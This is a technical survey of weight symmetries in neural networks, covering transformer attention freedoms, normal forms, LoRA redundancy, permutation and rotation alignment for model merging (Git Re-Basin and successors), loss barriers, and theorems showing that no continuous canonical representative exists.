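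GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry from each vector. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, move this subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. They use the rotation to align separately trained models. The converted network computes the same function but has a slightly different architecture. GPT-2 can also keep LayerNorm if O leaves the vector of all ones unchanged.

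Another obstacle in GPT-2 is that it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. Absorbing the last normalization's scales must change the matrix used for prediction but not the one used for embedding, so the two must become separate matrices.

| Freedom | What changes | Size for 12 layers of 12 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and keys | An invertible matrix per head | 589,824 dimensions, or 9,216 with RoPE |
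| Values and outputs | An invertible matrix per head | 589,824 dimensions |
| Head order | The heads within a layer | 12! orderings per layer |
| Feed-forward order | The neurons within a layer | 3,072! orderings per layer |
| Residual stream | One orthogonal matrix for the model | 294,528 dimensions, after the conversion to RMSNorm |

### How complete is the list?

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, settle the question for one attention layer without RoPE. They consider two settings that give the same output for every input sequence of every length. Reordering the heads and applying the matrices A and B then always turns one setting into the other, under three conditions:

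- The head size is no larger than the size of the token vectors.
- The products W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O of every head have the highest rank that the head size allows.
- No two heads of a layer have the same query-key product.

Random weights satisfy the last two conditions with probability one. The proof resembles Sussmann's for tanh neurons. Heads with different query-key products are linearly independent, so their sum is zero for all inputs only if all their value-output products are zero. The two settings therefore have the same products, up to the order of the heads. A matrix of rank 64 splits into two factors of width 64 in only one way, up to an invertible matrix between them.

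When these conditions fail, more settings of the weights are equivalent. For example, if two heads have the same query-key product, we can move any share of one head's value-output product to the other, just as we can move outgoing weight between two identical tanh neurons. If a head's value-output product is zero, its queries and keys can be anything.

Wang and Wang prove that the same group is complete for ordinary attention and that the smaller group is complete for RoPE. They assume weight matrices with full column rank and a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. In pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while the transformations they tried outside it caused large errors. These tests confirm the listed symmetries but can't rule out others, so completeness depends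 on the proof.

Wang and Wang also describe the symmetry group of a full model as the product of its layers' groups. This product covers only attention. It omits reorderings of feed-forward neurons, and their companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), assumes that the group leaves the feed-forward weights unchanged. The product also omits the rotation of the residual stream, because that rotation changes all layers together. Tran, Vo and colleagues include feed-forward reorderings in their group for a whole transformer block, but they show only that these preserve the function, not that the list is complete.

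Even the attention weights can change in more ways without affecting the function inside a GPT-2 model than in the theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues, because the theorem considers arbitrary inputs and GPT-2's attention layers receive only LayerNorm outputs. Once the next weights have absorbed LayerNorm's learned scales and offsets, the entries of each output vector sum to zero. Adding the same row to every row of W_Q then leaves the queries unchanged, because it adds to each query only that row times the sum of the input's entries, which is zero. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix cannot in general produce this change.

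Much less is known about several layers together. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, considers stacks of single-head attention layers without skip connections, feed-forward parts or masking of later tokens. For generic weights, the function the stack computes determines the product of all the value matrices and each layer's query-key product in the coordinates of the original input.

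The proof uses tokens that differ by a small amount ε. The first layer's scores change the average token at order ε² and shrink the differences between tokens to order ε³. The second layer therefore affects the average at order ε⁶ and the third at order ε¹⁸. Because these orders differ, the layers can be recovered one by one.

Recovery fails, for example, when the first layer's query-key product is zero. Every token then becomes the same average, so the scores in later layers are the same for every pair of tokens.

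In a numerical test, a change of weights that barely affects the function can also look like a symmetry. In one of Konda's examples, three layers have 96 weights, and the function changes along only 52 independent directions in weight space. When the weights were small, double-precision arithmetic detected only 40 of these directions. The other 12 belong to the last layer, and Konda needed 120-digit arithmetic to detect them. It is unknown how common such weak directions are in trained networks, or what the complete symmetry group is for a deep transformer with skip connections and several heads.

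### Normal forms for attention

The simplest way to remove the matrix freedom is to keep only the products W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O, which Theus and colleagues treat as the canonical description of a head. To test whether two generic attention layers are equivalent, we can then look for an order of the heads in which all the products match. However, a 768 × 768 product has six times as many entries as its two factors combined. With RoPE, the query-key product isn't enough, because the change in the example with the doubled query entry preserves the product but not the function.

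A singular value decomposition gives a normal form that keeps the original matrix sizes. It writes the query-key product as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative singular values. We then set

W_Q = U√Σ and W_K = V√Σ

with the singular values in decreasing order. For example, if W_Q has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and W_K has 3 and 0.5, with zeros elsewhere, the product has 6 and 0.5. Both matrices then become diagonal with entries of about 2.45 and 0.71.

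As Morrow notes, signs remain free, since a column of W_Q and the matching column of W_K can change sign together. One fix is to make the entry with the largest absolute value in each column of W_Q positive. Equal singular values are harder to handle, because the two corresponding columns can rotate together, so the rule needs a further condition. Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near ties make the form unstable, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate the columns by a large angle.

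This form has the smallest sum of squares among all weights with the same product, so it extends the balancing of ReLU neurons. Balancing alone would leave a rotation undetermined, as in linear layers. With RoPE, we only need to choose a scale and a rotation for each pair of entries. We can choose the scale that gives queries and keys equal norms, and the rotation that makes the first entry positive and the second entry zero in a chosen row of W_Q.

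We can also choose A to turn the top 64 × 64 block of each head's W_Q into the identity matrix. This leaves no ties to break or signs to choose, but it fails if the block is singular and produces very large weights if the block is nearly singular.

### Setting the whole query matrix to the identity

Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, go further and replace the query matrix of a whole layer with the identity. This 768 × 768 matrix consists of the query matrices of the layer's 12 heads, placed side by side. Fixing it in all 12 layers removes about 7.1 million weights. That is 12 times the query-key freedom of the heads, so most of the reduction must come from something other than that freedom.

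A change of coordinates in the residual stream can turn a layer's query matrix into the identity. The stream carries xW_Q instead of x, and the other weights change to compensate. Without normalization, this works exactly for any one layer whose query matrix is invertible. But another layer would generally need different coordinates, and the skip connection around the feed-forward part forces the coordinates before and after it to be the same. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that, again without normalization, all layers can have identity query matrices if that skip connection is absent or if all layers share their weights.

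GPT-2 meets none of these conditions, so the theorems do not show that it can do without query matrices. Karbevski and Mijoski tested this by training models of GPT-2's design from scratch on about 29.5 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 84.95 million | 2.944 |
| Identity queries | 77.88 million | 2.944 |
| Standard with smaller feed-forward layers | 77.88 million | 2.955 |
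| Standard with shorter token vectors | 79.73 million | 2.956 |
| Identity queries with larger feed-forward layers | 84.95 million | 2.929 |

The models with identity queries used peak learning rates about three to four times as high as the standard models, which kept the usual GPT-2 setting, so tuning could explain some of the difference. The experiments have also not yet been repeated with other random seeds. It is safer to conclude that a model of this size can learn about equally well without query weights than to conclude, as Karbevski and Mijoski do, that these weights contribute nothing to generalization.

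### Working with invariant quantities

François and Ravera propose an invariant approach that replaces a head's weights with the query-key and value-output products. It also replaces the token vectors with the table of all dot products between them, which stays the same if all the vectors rotate together. Training would then move only in directions that change these quantities. The proposal is conceptual and includes no benchmarks.

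For queries and keys, they list only rotations as symmetries, because they apply the same matrix to both, and only an orthogonal matrix then preserves the dot product. This gives 2,016 dimensions per head. Applying the inverse to the keys instead would allow every invertible matrix, which gives 4,096. The restriction doesn't weaken their method, because the query-key product is invariant under the larger group too.

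### Low-rank adapters

The same freedom appears in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a large model by training relatively few weights. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer uses W + BA. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B and A with BG⁻¹ and GA leaves the product BA unchanged. With r = 8 and a 768 × 768 weight matrix, B and A have 12,288 weights in total and r² = 64 redundant dimensions.

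This is a small share, but ignoring it can ruin an average of two adapters. For example, with r = 1, a single entry of the correction might be the product of 2 and 3 in one adapter and of −2 and −3 in the other. Both products are 6, but averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, so the correction disappears. Averaging the products gives the correct value, 6. However, the average of two rank-8 products can have rank 16, which is too high for an adapter of the original size.

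A singular value decomposition of BA gives a normal form, with the same ambiguities from tied singular values and signs as before. This form depends only on the adapter, because G cancels within it. Training usually starts with B = 0, where every A gives the same correction, so the fibre is larger than the orbit. For r = 1, the weights with BA = 0 form two linear subspaces, one where B = 0 and one where A = 0, which meet where both are zero.

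### Searching for symmetries automatically

People found all these symmetries by noticing that something cancels in a formula. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao and colleagues instead train an auxiliary neural network to propose changes of weights. The training objective penalizes changes in the original network's output and requires two successive changes of weights to match a single combined change, as in a group. Another term keeps the changes of weights from shrinking to zero, because making no change would otherwise satisfy the objective perfectly.

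On small linear and ReLU networks, the method recovered the known matrix and rescaling symmetries to a good approximation. For large models, the researchers search for symmetries in small parts of the network. A symmetry of a part is also a symmetry of the whole network if the rest of the network depends on the part's weights only through the part's output.

For a fixed batch of k inputs, they prove that if a feed-forward block has more than k neurons, any symmetry in a broad class can be broken down into steps that each involve at most k + 1 neurons. In each step, one neuron changes and up to k others compensate.

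A transformer's feed-forward layer treats each token as a separate input. For a fixed text of 1,024 tokens, the recipe for finite batches gives up to 2,048 · 1,536 = 3,145,728 free directions among the 4,718,592 feed-forward weights of a single GPT-2 small layer. That is more than twice as many as attention has in the whole model, but these directions are free only for that text.

Zhao and colleagues tried the search on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, using a fixed text of 16 tokens. The learned change moved the selected weights by only 0.069%. The model's next-token scores drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Without the compensating neurons, the drift was 49 times larger than with them. An exact formula for this kind of symmetry already exists, so the experiment mainly tests whether the search works at scale.

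They also searched for symmetries in a case where their formula does not apply directly, changing the first and last weight matrices of a three-layer tanh network while keeping the middle one fixed. On 24 fixed inputs, the output again drifted much less than under random changes. A small drift can suggest a new symmetry but does not prove that an exact one exists, and a failed search does not rule one out.

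## How can two separately trained networks be put into matching coordinates?

A normal form standardizes each network's weights independently. Alignment, more modestly, takes two separately trained networks and moves one along its orbit until its weights are as close as possible to the other's. One reason to align networks is to average their weights. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single network, but averaging only makes sense if weights in the same position serve the same function in both networks.

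Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network without biases can compute |x| with two ReLU neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are (w, a) = (1, 1) and (−1, 1), or with the same neurons in the opposite order. If we average these two networks, both incoming weights become zero, so the output is zero for every x. If we first swap the neurons of one network, the two networks are identical and averaging changes nothing.

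### The loss barrier

The loss barrier measures this damage. For two networks with parameters θ_A and θ_B and a loss L, it is

B = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)·L(θ_A) + λ·L(θ_B)]

where λ runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the network at position λ computes |1 − 2λ|·|x|. With inputs 1 and −1 and squared error, its loss is (1 − |1 − 2λ|)², which rises from 0 at either end to 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1.

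Some papers subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead of the weighted one. If the loss rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 along the line, that version reports a barrier of 0.1, while the weighted version reports none. Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. ("Mode" here means a solution that training finds.)

### The permutation conjecture

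Networks that start from different random weights usually have a high barrier between them. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that this barrier comes from differences in the order of the neurons. They proposed that, for wide enough networks, the neurons in most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of those solutions. They left out rescaling because training tends to balance the weights anyway, but does not push the neurons toward any particular order.

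They proved a result of this kind for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, but only for random weights before training. With h neurons and d inputs, the neurons can be reordered so that the interpolated network's output differs from the interpolation of the two networks' outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)). This bound shrinks so slowly that, for images with 784 pixels, halving it takes about 10⁴⁷³ times as many neurons.

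Entezari and colleagues' evidence for trained networks is indirect. Trying every order was feasible only up to 16 neurons, so they compared two collections of networks. One came from separate training runs, and the other consisted of random reorderings of a single trained network, so the right reordering was known to exist. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers in the two collections changed with width and depth in much the same way. But Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) objected in *Git Re-Basin* that this would also be true if separately trained networks had barriers that no reordering could remove. Entezari and colleagues' search algorithm was also weak. In deep image networks it failed to lower the barrier even between reordered copies of the same network, so its failures there don't show whether a good reordering exists.

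Later theory covers other special cases. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. They find that as width grows, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers linear networks with invertible weight matrices. In these networks, the zero-loss settings form separate pieces that differ in the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two neurons changes such a sign, so reordering can bring any two solutions into the same piece, where a path of zero loss joins them, though the path may not be straight.

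### Weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues developed much faster ways to search for a reordering. Their main method, weight matching, needs only the weights. With one hidden layer, we list each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then look for the order of B's neurons that minimizes the squared distance to A. Reordering B's neurons doesn't change the norm of its parameter vector, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product with A's parameter vector.

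Suppose network A has the neurons (w, b, a) = (3, −6, 2) and (1, 0, 1), and B has (1.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (2.8, −6.2, 2.1). The dot products are:

| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's first neuron | 4.5 | 49.8 |
| A's second neuron | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Keeping the order gives a total of 4.5 + 4.9 = 9.4, and swapping gives 49.8 + 2.0 = 51.8, so we swap. Both of A's neurons score higher with B's second neuron, but each neuron can have only one partner. Finding the best one-to-one pairing in such a table is called the linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms solve it exactly in polynomial time. At x = 1, the two networks output 1 and 1.08. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs about 1.05 with the swap and 0 without it.

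Reordering alone does not correct for scale. Suppose we divide the incoming weight and bias of B's first neuron by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100. B still computes the same function, but keeping the order now scores about 185 and swapping scores only 140, so the method pairs the wrong neurons. Balancing both networks first would prevent this.

In a deep network, one layer's outgoing weights lead to the neurons of the next, so we can't compare those weights until we have ordered the next layer, and vice versa. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders is NP-hard once there are two hidden layers, and that even getting arbitrarily close to the best score is hard. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, a known hard problem where the rows and columns of a matrix must share one order. Adding a large multiple of the identity to one weight matrix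 and subtracting it from the other forces two adjacent layers to use the same order, which reproduces that problem.

If all layers but one are fixed, however, the remaining layer is an ordinary assignment problem. This leads to an alternating method:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. For each one, compute the table of dot products from the incoming and outgoing weights, using the current order of the neighbouring layers, and solve the assignment problem.
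3. Repeat until no layer changes.

Every change raises the total dot product and there are finitely many orders, so the method must stop, though possibly at an order that isn't the best overall. The method took 3 seconds for three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the merged network classified 51% of images correctly when the method was run until it converged, but only about 7% after a single pass.

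### Matching by activations or by loss

Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons with similar outputs. Each layer is then a separate assignment problem, which can be solved exactly. Learned matching searches for the reordering of network B's neurons that gives the lowest loss when B's weights are averaged with network A's. A reordering can't change by small steps, so the method adjusts unrestricted weights and rounds them to the nearest reordering of B whenever it computes the loss. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding.

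| Method | What it optimizes | Needs data | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight matching | Distance between weights | No | Seconds to minutes |
| Activation matching | Distance between neuron outputs | Inputs only | About one pass through the data |
| Learned matching | Loss of the averaged network | Inputs and labels | A full training loop |

In Ainsworth and colleagues' tests, learned matching gave the lowest barriers, but weight matching came surprisingly close.

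### What Git Re-Basin achieved

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching achieved the first zero barrier between separately trained ResNets, but these were 32 times as wide as the standard ResNet-20. A barrier remained at the standard width. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

The ResNets in the CIFAR-10 experiment used layer normalization. With batch normalization, the recorded statistics are wrong for the merged network after averaging and must be recomputed. According to *BUMP* (2026), Jordan and colleagues extended the results to networks with batch normalization and networks with no normalization in 2022.

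Ainsworth and colleagues also report that the methods failed early in training, for VGG image networks on handwritten digits, for some learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, an image architecture with few reordering symmetries. Some pairs of networks can't be matched by any reordering. In their counterexample, the task is to recognize points with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One network computes whether x₂ > 0 in its first hidden layer and whether x₁ < 0 in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but reordering never moves a neuron to another layer. The conjecture can therefore hold only if training rarely produces such pairs.

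### Low barriers without matching

A low barrier also doesn't prove that two networks are aligned. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering them, and the averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. Random reorderings also did little harm. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, averaging reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points without reordering and by 5.1 points with weight matching. Ainsworth and colleagues had reached a zero barrier at that width with weight matching, so the comparison may depend on details of training.

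The function |x| again shows how this can happen. Give each network four neurons, and let A use only the first two and B only the last two:

| | Neurons (w, a) | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) | \|x\| |
| B | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | \|x\| |
| Average | (½, ½), (−½, ½), (½, ½), (−½, ½) | ½\|x\| |

The average contains both networks side by side, at reduced strength. In a classifier, multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted label, but it does change the loss. Ito and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores before softmax. After this correction, the loss barrier approached zero as width increased.

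In real networks the two solutions use largely separate directions in each layer, rather than separate neurons. This is possible because the trained weight matrices have low rank. Ito and colleagues report that the effect disappears with weaker weight decay, which leads to matrices of higher rank. So averaging can succeed in very wide networks because the two solutions barely interfere, and a good average is weak evidence of which neurons correspond.

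### Transformers need rotations

Reordering alone was not enough for transformers, so Theus and colleagues look for a rotation or reflection of the residual stream as well as an order for the heads and feed-forward neurons of each layer. They compare heads by their query-key and value-output products.

Their version of weight matching alternates between updating the orders and updating the rotation. Let R_A and R_B contain the weights along the residual stream, and let UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of R_Bᵀ·R_A. For fixed orders, the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes ‖R_A − R_B·O‖² is exactly UVᵀ. Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching. At each step it interpolates between A and the aligned B at a random position between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the loss on a batch of training data, and adjusts the orders and the rotation to lower that loss.

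They tested two kinds of model, both with six layers and eight heads per layer:

- **Vision transformers** process an image as a sequence of small patches. These had token vectors of size 256, feed-forward layers of 512 neurons and about 3 million parameters.
- **Small GPT-2 models** had token vectors of size 512, feed-forward layers of 2,048 neurons and about 45 million parameters, more than half of them in the token embeddings. Their training text was BookCorpus, a collection of books.

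The barriers on test data were:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The fourth row allows the entries of the residual stream to change order but not to rotate. Only the combination of learning and rotation removed the barrier between the vision transformers, and some of the barrier remained in GPT-2. Learning barely changed the orders that weight matching had found and mostly made small corrections to the rotation. When learning did not start from weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 epochs.

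Learned matching preserves B's function exactly, so the zero barriers show that a good alignment exists for these models. But it needs labelled task data and directly optimizes the loss between the two networks, so it is less useful when only the weights are available. Theus and colleagues didn't test models of the size now in common use.

### The role of the optimizer

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW, a version of Adam, has long been standard for language models. Muon is newer and makes each update of a weight matrix act about equally strongly in all directions. The weight matrices trained with AdamW ended up with a few unusually large singular values, while those trained with Muon had more even ones.

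This made little difference when both networks came from the same optimizer. After learned alignment on five text datasets, the barriers were 0.26 to 0.45 for pairs of AdamW networks and 0.18 to 0.43 for pairs of Muon networks. On BookCorpus, they were 0.34 and 0.32, respectively. A path with one bend, whose position the researchers also trained, reduced all of these barriers to 0.06 or less. Such a path also joined an AdamW network to a Muon network, with losses of 3.51 and 3.48 at the ends and at most 3.55 at the points the researchers reported in between.

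In principle, though, the choice of optimizer can determine whether a low-loss path connects two solutions. Zhang and colleagues construct a task for a network with two hidden neurons where every continuous path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½. Reordering the neurons doesn't remove this barrier, because the conditions that define the two kinds of solution don't depend on neuron order. The network is very small, and they assume that each optimizer ends at a solution within a particular norm limit, so we can't use this example to predict what happens in large models.

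### Networks built without the symmetries

If symmetries cause the barriers, the asymmetric networks in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* should need no alignment. They come in two designs. One freezes a different random selection of each neuron's incoming weights at random values. The other replaces the activation function with sigmoid(Fx)·x, where F is a fixed random matrix that mixes the neurons. The barriers at the midpoint were:

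| Network | Standard | Standard, after Git Re-Basin | Mixing activation | Frozen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Frozen weights worked better than alignment in every row. This may be because Git Re-Basin missed the best reorderings, or because other symmetries matter. But the mixing activation also removes the reordering and rescaling symmetries, and it did worse than alignment. So removing these symmetries isn't enough to remove the barrier.

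The frozen weights may work for another reason. Both networks in a pair have the same frozen values, which are much larger than typical trained weights. These shared values could push the neuron in a given position towards the same role in both networks.

### Why alignment is not a canonical form

Aligning a network to a reference selects one member of its orbit, but which member can depend on the reference. Sorting neurons by bias needs no reference, whereas choosing representatives consistently by alignment would require everyone to use the same reference network. The exact closest match would then be the same whichever equivalent weights we start from, apart from ties. Weight matching doesn't guarantee this for deep networks, because it can stop at different neuron orders depending on where it starts.

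Matching each pair separately can even give contradictory results. Take three networks, each with two tanh neurons (w, a) and no biases:

- A: (3, 2) and (1, 2)
- B: (3, 3) and (1, 1)
- C: (1, 4) and (2, 1)

| Pair | Score if we keep the order | Score if we swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 18 | 14 |
| B and C | 18 | 14 |
| A and C | 15 | 17 |

The first neuron of A matches the first of B, which matches the first of C. But matching A directly to C pairs the first neuron of A with the second of C. Following the matches from A to B to C and back to A therefore swaps the neurons of A.

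This matters for the conjecture, which requires one reordering per network that works with all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence only shows that each pair has a suitable reordering. The paper offers some initial evidence for the stronger claim by showing that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases.

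Cycle-consistent matching prevents the contradiction by giving each network one reordering into a shared order and matching pairs only through that order. Following the matches from one network through the others and back then returns each unit to itself. In the example, the best consistent choice keeps all three orders, with a total score of 18 + 18 + 15 = 51. Matching each pair separately gives a total of 53, but no single set of orders produces all three of those matches.

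In *C2M3*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues optimize the reorderings of all layers together under this consistency requirement, without using any data. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) compares the method with Git Re-Basin. After a cycle of Git Re-Basin matches, a network ended up in a different low-loss region from the one it started in, whereas C2M3 returned exactly the original weights. The requirement guarantees this exact return, so a better test is how well the merged networks perform. The thesis also reports a significant improvement over earlier methods on that test.

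Ainsworth and colleagues merge several networks by repeatedly aligning one of them to the average of the rest. With five networks trained on handwritten digits, the merged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 for the best single one, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% instead of about 98.6%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticizes aligning to the average, because the average of networks that aren't yet aligned may itself be a poor network. It proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. This avoids that problem, but the result can depend on which networks are paired first.

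## Can a representative always be chosen continuously?

Similar networks should ideally have similar representatives. A selection rule is continuous if a small change to the original weights never makes the selected weights jump. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that if the rule has a jump, some continuous program that takes the selected weights as input will give clearly different answers for networks that are almost the same.

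### Scale

For positive rescaling, a continuous rule is easy to find. The unit-norm rule, which includes the bias in the incoming norm, is continuous wherever that norm is not zero.

No continuous rule covers the zero weights too. Consider a neuron with an incoming weight w, an outgoing weight a and no bias. The settings (w, a) = (0.001, 1) and (1, 0.001) lie on the same orbit, so they have the same representative. But (0.001, 1) is close to (0, 1), whose orbit is the positive a-axis, and (1, 0.001) is close to (1, 0), whose orbit is the positive w-axis. If we replace 0.001 with values ever closer to zero, a continuous rule would have to move the shared representative towards a point on each axis at once, which is impossible.

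This failure is fairly harmless because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute the zero function. A rule that picks one representative for each fibre can select (0, 0) for both, and the balanced weights approach (0, 0) as the small weight, here 0.001, shrinks to zero.

### Reordering

If each neuron had only one number, sorting would be continuous. Suppose two neurons have the values 1.9 and 2.0, and we gradually raise the 1.9 to 2.1. The sorted list changes continuously from (1.9, 2.0) to (2.0, 2.1), because the two values are equal when the neurons change places. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sorting two lists of single numbers never increases the distance between them.

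With two numbers per neuron, there is no continuous rule at all. Take a unit vector p in the plane and the network

f(x) = ReLU(p·x) + ReLU(−p·x) = |p·x|

Suppose a network has two neurons with weight vectors p and −p. Rotating p continuously by half a circle swaps the two weight vectors, so the network returns to the orbit where it started.

Suppose a continuous rule lists p first at the start. The two vectors always point in opposite directions, so the rule cannot switch which one it lists first without a jump. It must keep listing p first all the way round, and p ends where −p started. But the orbit is then the same as at the start, so the rule must list first the vector that is now where p started, which is −p. This is a contradiction, so every rule jumps somewhere along the way.

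Sorting by the horizontal coordinate jumps when p is vertical:

| Angle of p | First neuron on the list | Second neuron on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89° | (−0.017, −1.000) | (0.017, 1.000) |
| 91° | (−0.017, 1.000) | (0.017, −1.000) |

Another sorting rule would only move the jump to a different angle. Positive rescaling cannot remove the jump either, because it never reverses a vector. Even a network with one input has this problem, because a neuron's weight and bias can serve as the two coordinates.

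### Signs and attention heads

For the sign flips of a tanh neuron with one output, the rule "make the outgoing weight positive" is continuous as long as that weight is not zero. With two inputs and two outputs, the neuron computes q·tanh(p·x), where p and q are vectors in the plane. Rotating both gradually by 180 degrees turns them into −p and −q, which give the same function. Neither vector is zero at any point in the rotation, so the representative chosen by a continuous rule would end with the opposite signs from those it started with. But the rule must choose the same representative at the start and the end, because the function is the same, so no continuous rule exists even when both vectors are nonzero.

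The same problem arises for an attention head of size 1. Its query and key matrices are single columns u and v, and only the product uvᵀ affects the scores. Requiring u and v to have equal norms fixes their scale, but flipping both signs still leaves the product unchanged. Let u and v both be the unit vector at angle φ. As φ goes from 89° to 91°, no entry of the product changes by more than 0.035. But if we fix the sign by making the first entry of u positive, u jumps from about (0, 1) to about (0, −1) as φ passes 90°.

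Adding 63 fixed columns to each matrix extends the argument to a head of size 64, provided the token vectors have more than 64 entries. Therefore, no choice of signs can make the singular value normal form continuous.

### The general theorem

Dym and colleagues study n points in d dimensions, written as the columns of a d × n matrix. The neurons of a network with one hidden layer form such a set, with each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights as its coordinates. The theorem gives exact conditions for rotations, and the result for permutations was partly known before:

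| Symmetry | No continuous rule if | Continuous rule otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering the points | n > 1 and d > 1 | Sorting, for d = 1 |
| Rotations | n ≥ d ≥ 2 | Exists for n < d |
| Rotations and reflections | n > d ≥ 1 | Replace the matrix X with the symmetric square root of XᵀX |

The last row applies to the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, d is 768, and far more than 768 weight vectors rotate together, so no continuous rule can fix the rotation for all weights.

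The proofs use the quotient space, in which each orbit is a single point. A continuous rule for choosing representatives would give a continuous map from this space to the parameter space. Applying this map to an orbit, and then the map from weights to orbits, must return the original orbit.

Suppose the symmetry flips the signs of two numbers together, and consider the points (x₁, x₂) on a circle centered at the origin. Opposite points share an orbit, so the quotient is also a circle, and half a turn around the original circle is a full turn around the quotient. A closed loop on the original circle makes a whole number of turns, so its image in the quotient makes an even number. A continuous choice of representatives would send a loop that goes once around the quotient to a closed loop on the original circle whose image also goes around once, which is impossible because one is odd.

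Two points in the plane have four coordinates in total, and the settings whose squared coordinates sum to 1 form a three-dimensional sphere in four-dimensional space. Treating settings that differ only by a rotation as equivalent gives a quotient that is an ordinary sphere, like the surface of a ball. A continuous rule for choosing representatives would place a copy of this surface inside the three-dimensional sphere, where it can shrink to a point. Mapping that shrinking back to the quotient would shrink the ordinary sphere to a point within itself, which is impossible, so no such rule exists. Dym and colleagues extend the result to higher dimensions by induction.

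Physicists met the same obstruction in gauge theory. In 1978 Vladimir Gribov found that, in theories like that of the strong nuclear force, a standard gauge condition can leave several equivalent descriptions of one field. Isadore Singer proved the same year that no continuous condition selects exactly one description of every field for such theories on a four-dimensional sphere. One remedy is to work only in a region where each field has a single description, much as sorting tanh neurons by bias keeps only one wedge of parameter space.

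### Accepting some jumps

In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) point out that sorting neurons by bias is continuous except where two biases in a layer are equal, and that the set of weights with such ties has zero volume.

However, a training path can easily cross a set of zero volume. Each possible tie between two biases forms a wall in parameter space, and the two neurons cannot swap places in the ordering without crossing it. Near-ties are also common in wide layers. If we draw 512 biases uniformly between 0 and 1, the smallest gap between them is about 0.000004 on average. Dayan and colleagues note that storing the biases with low precision makes exact ties more likely. If the biases can take only 256 values, a layer of 512 neurons must have exact ties.

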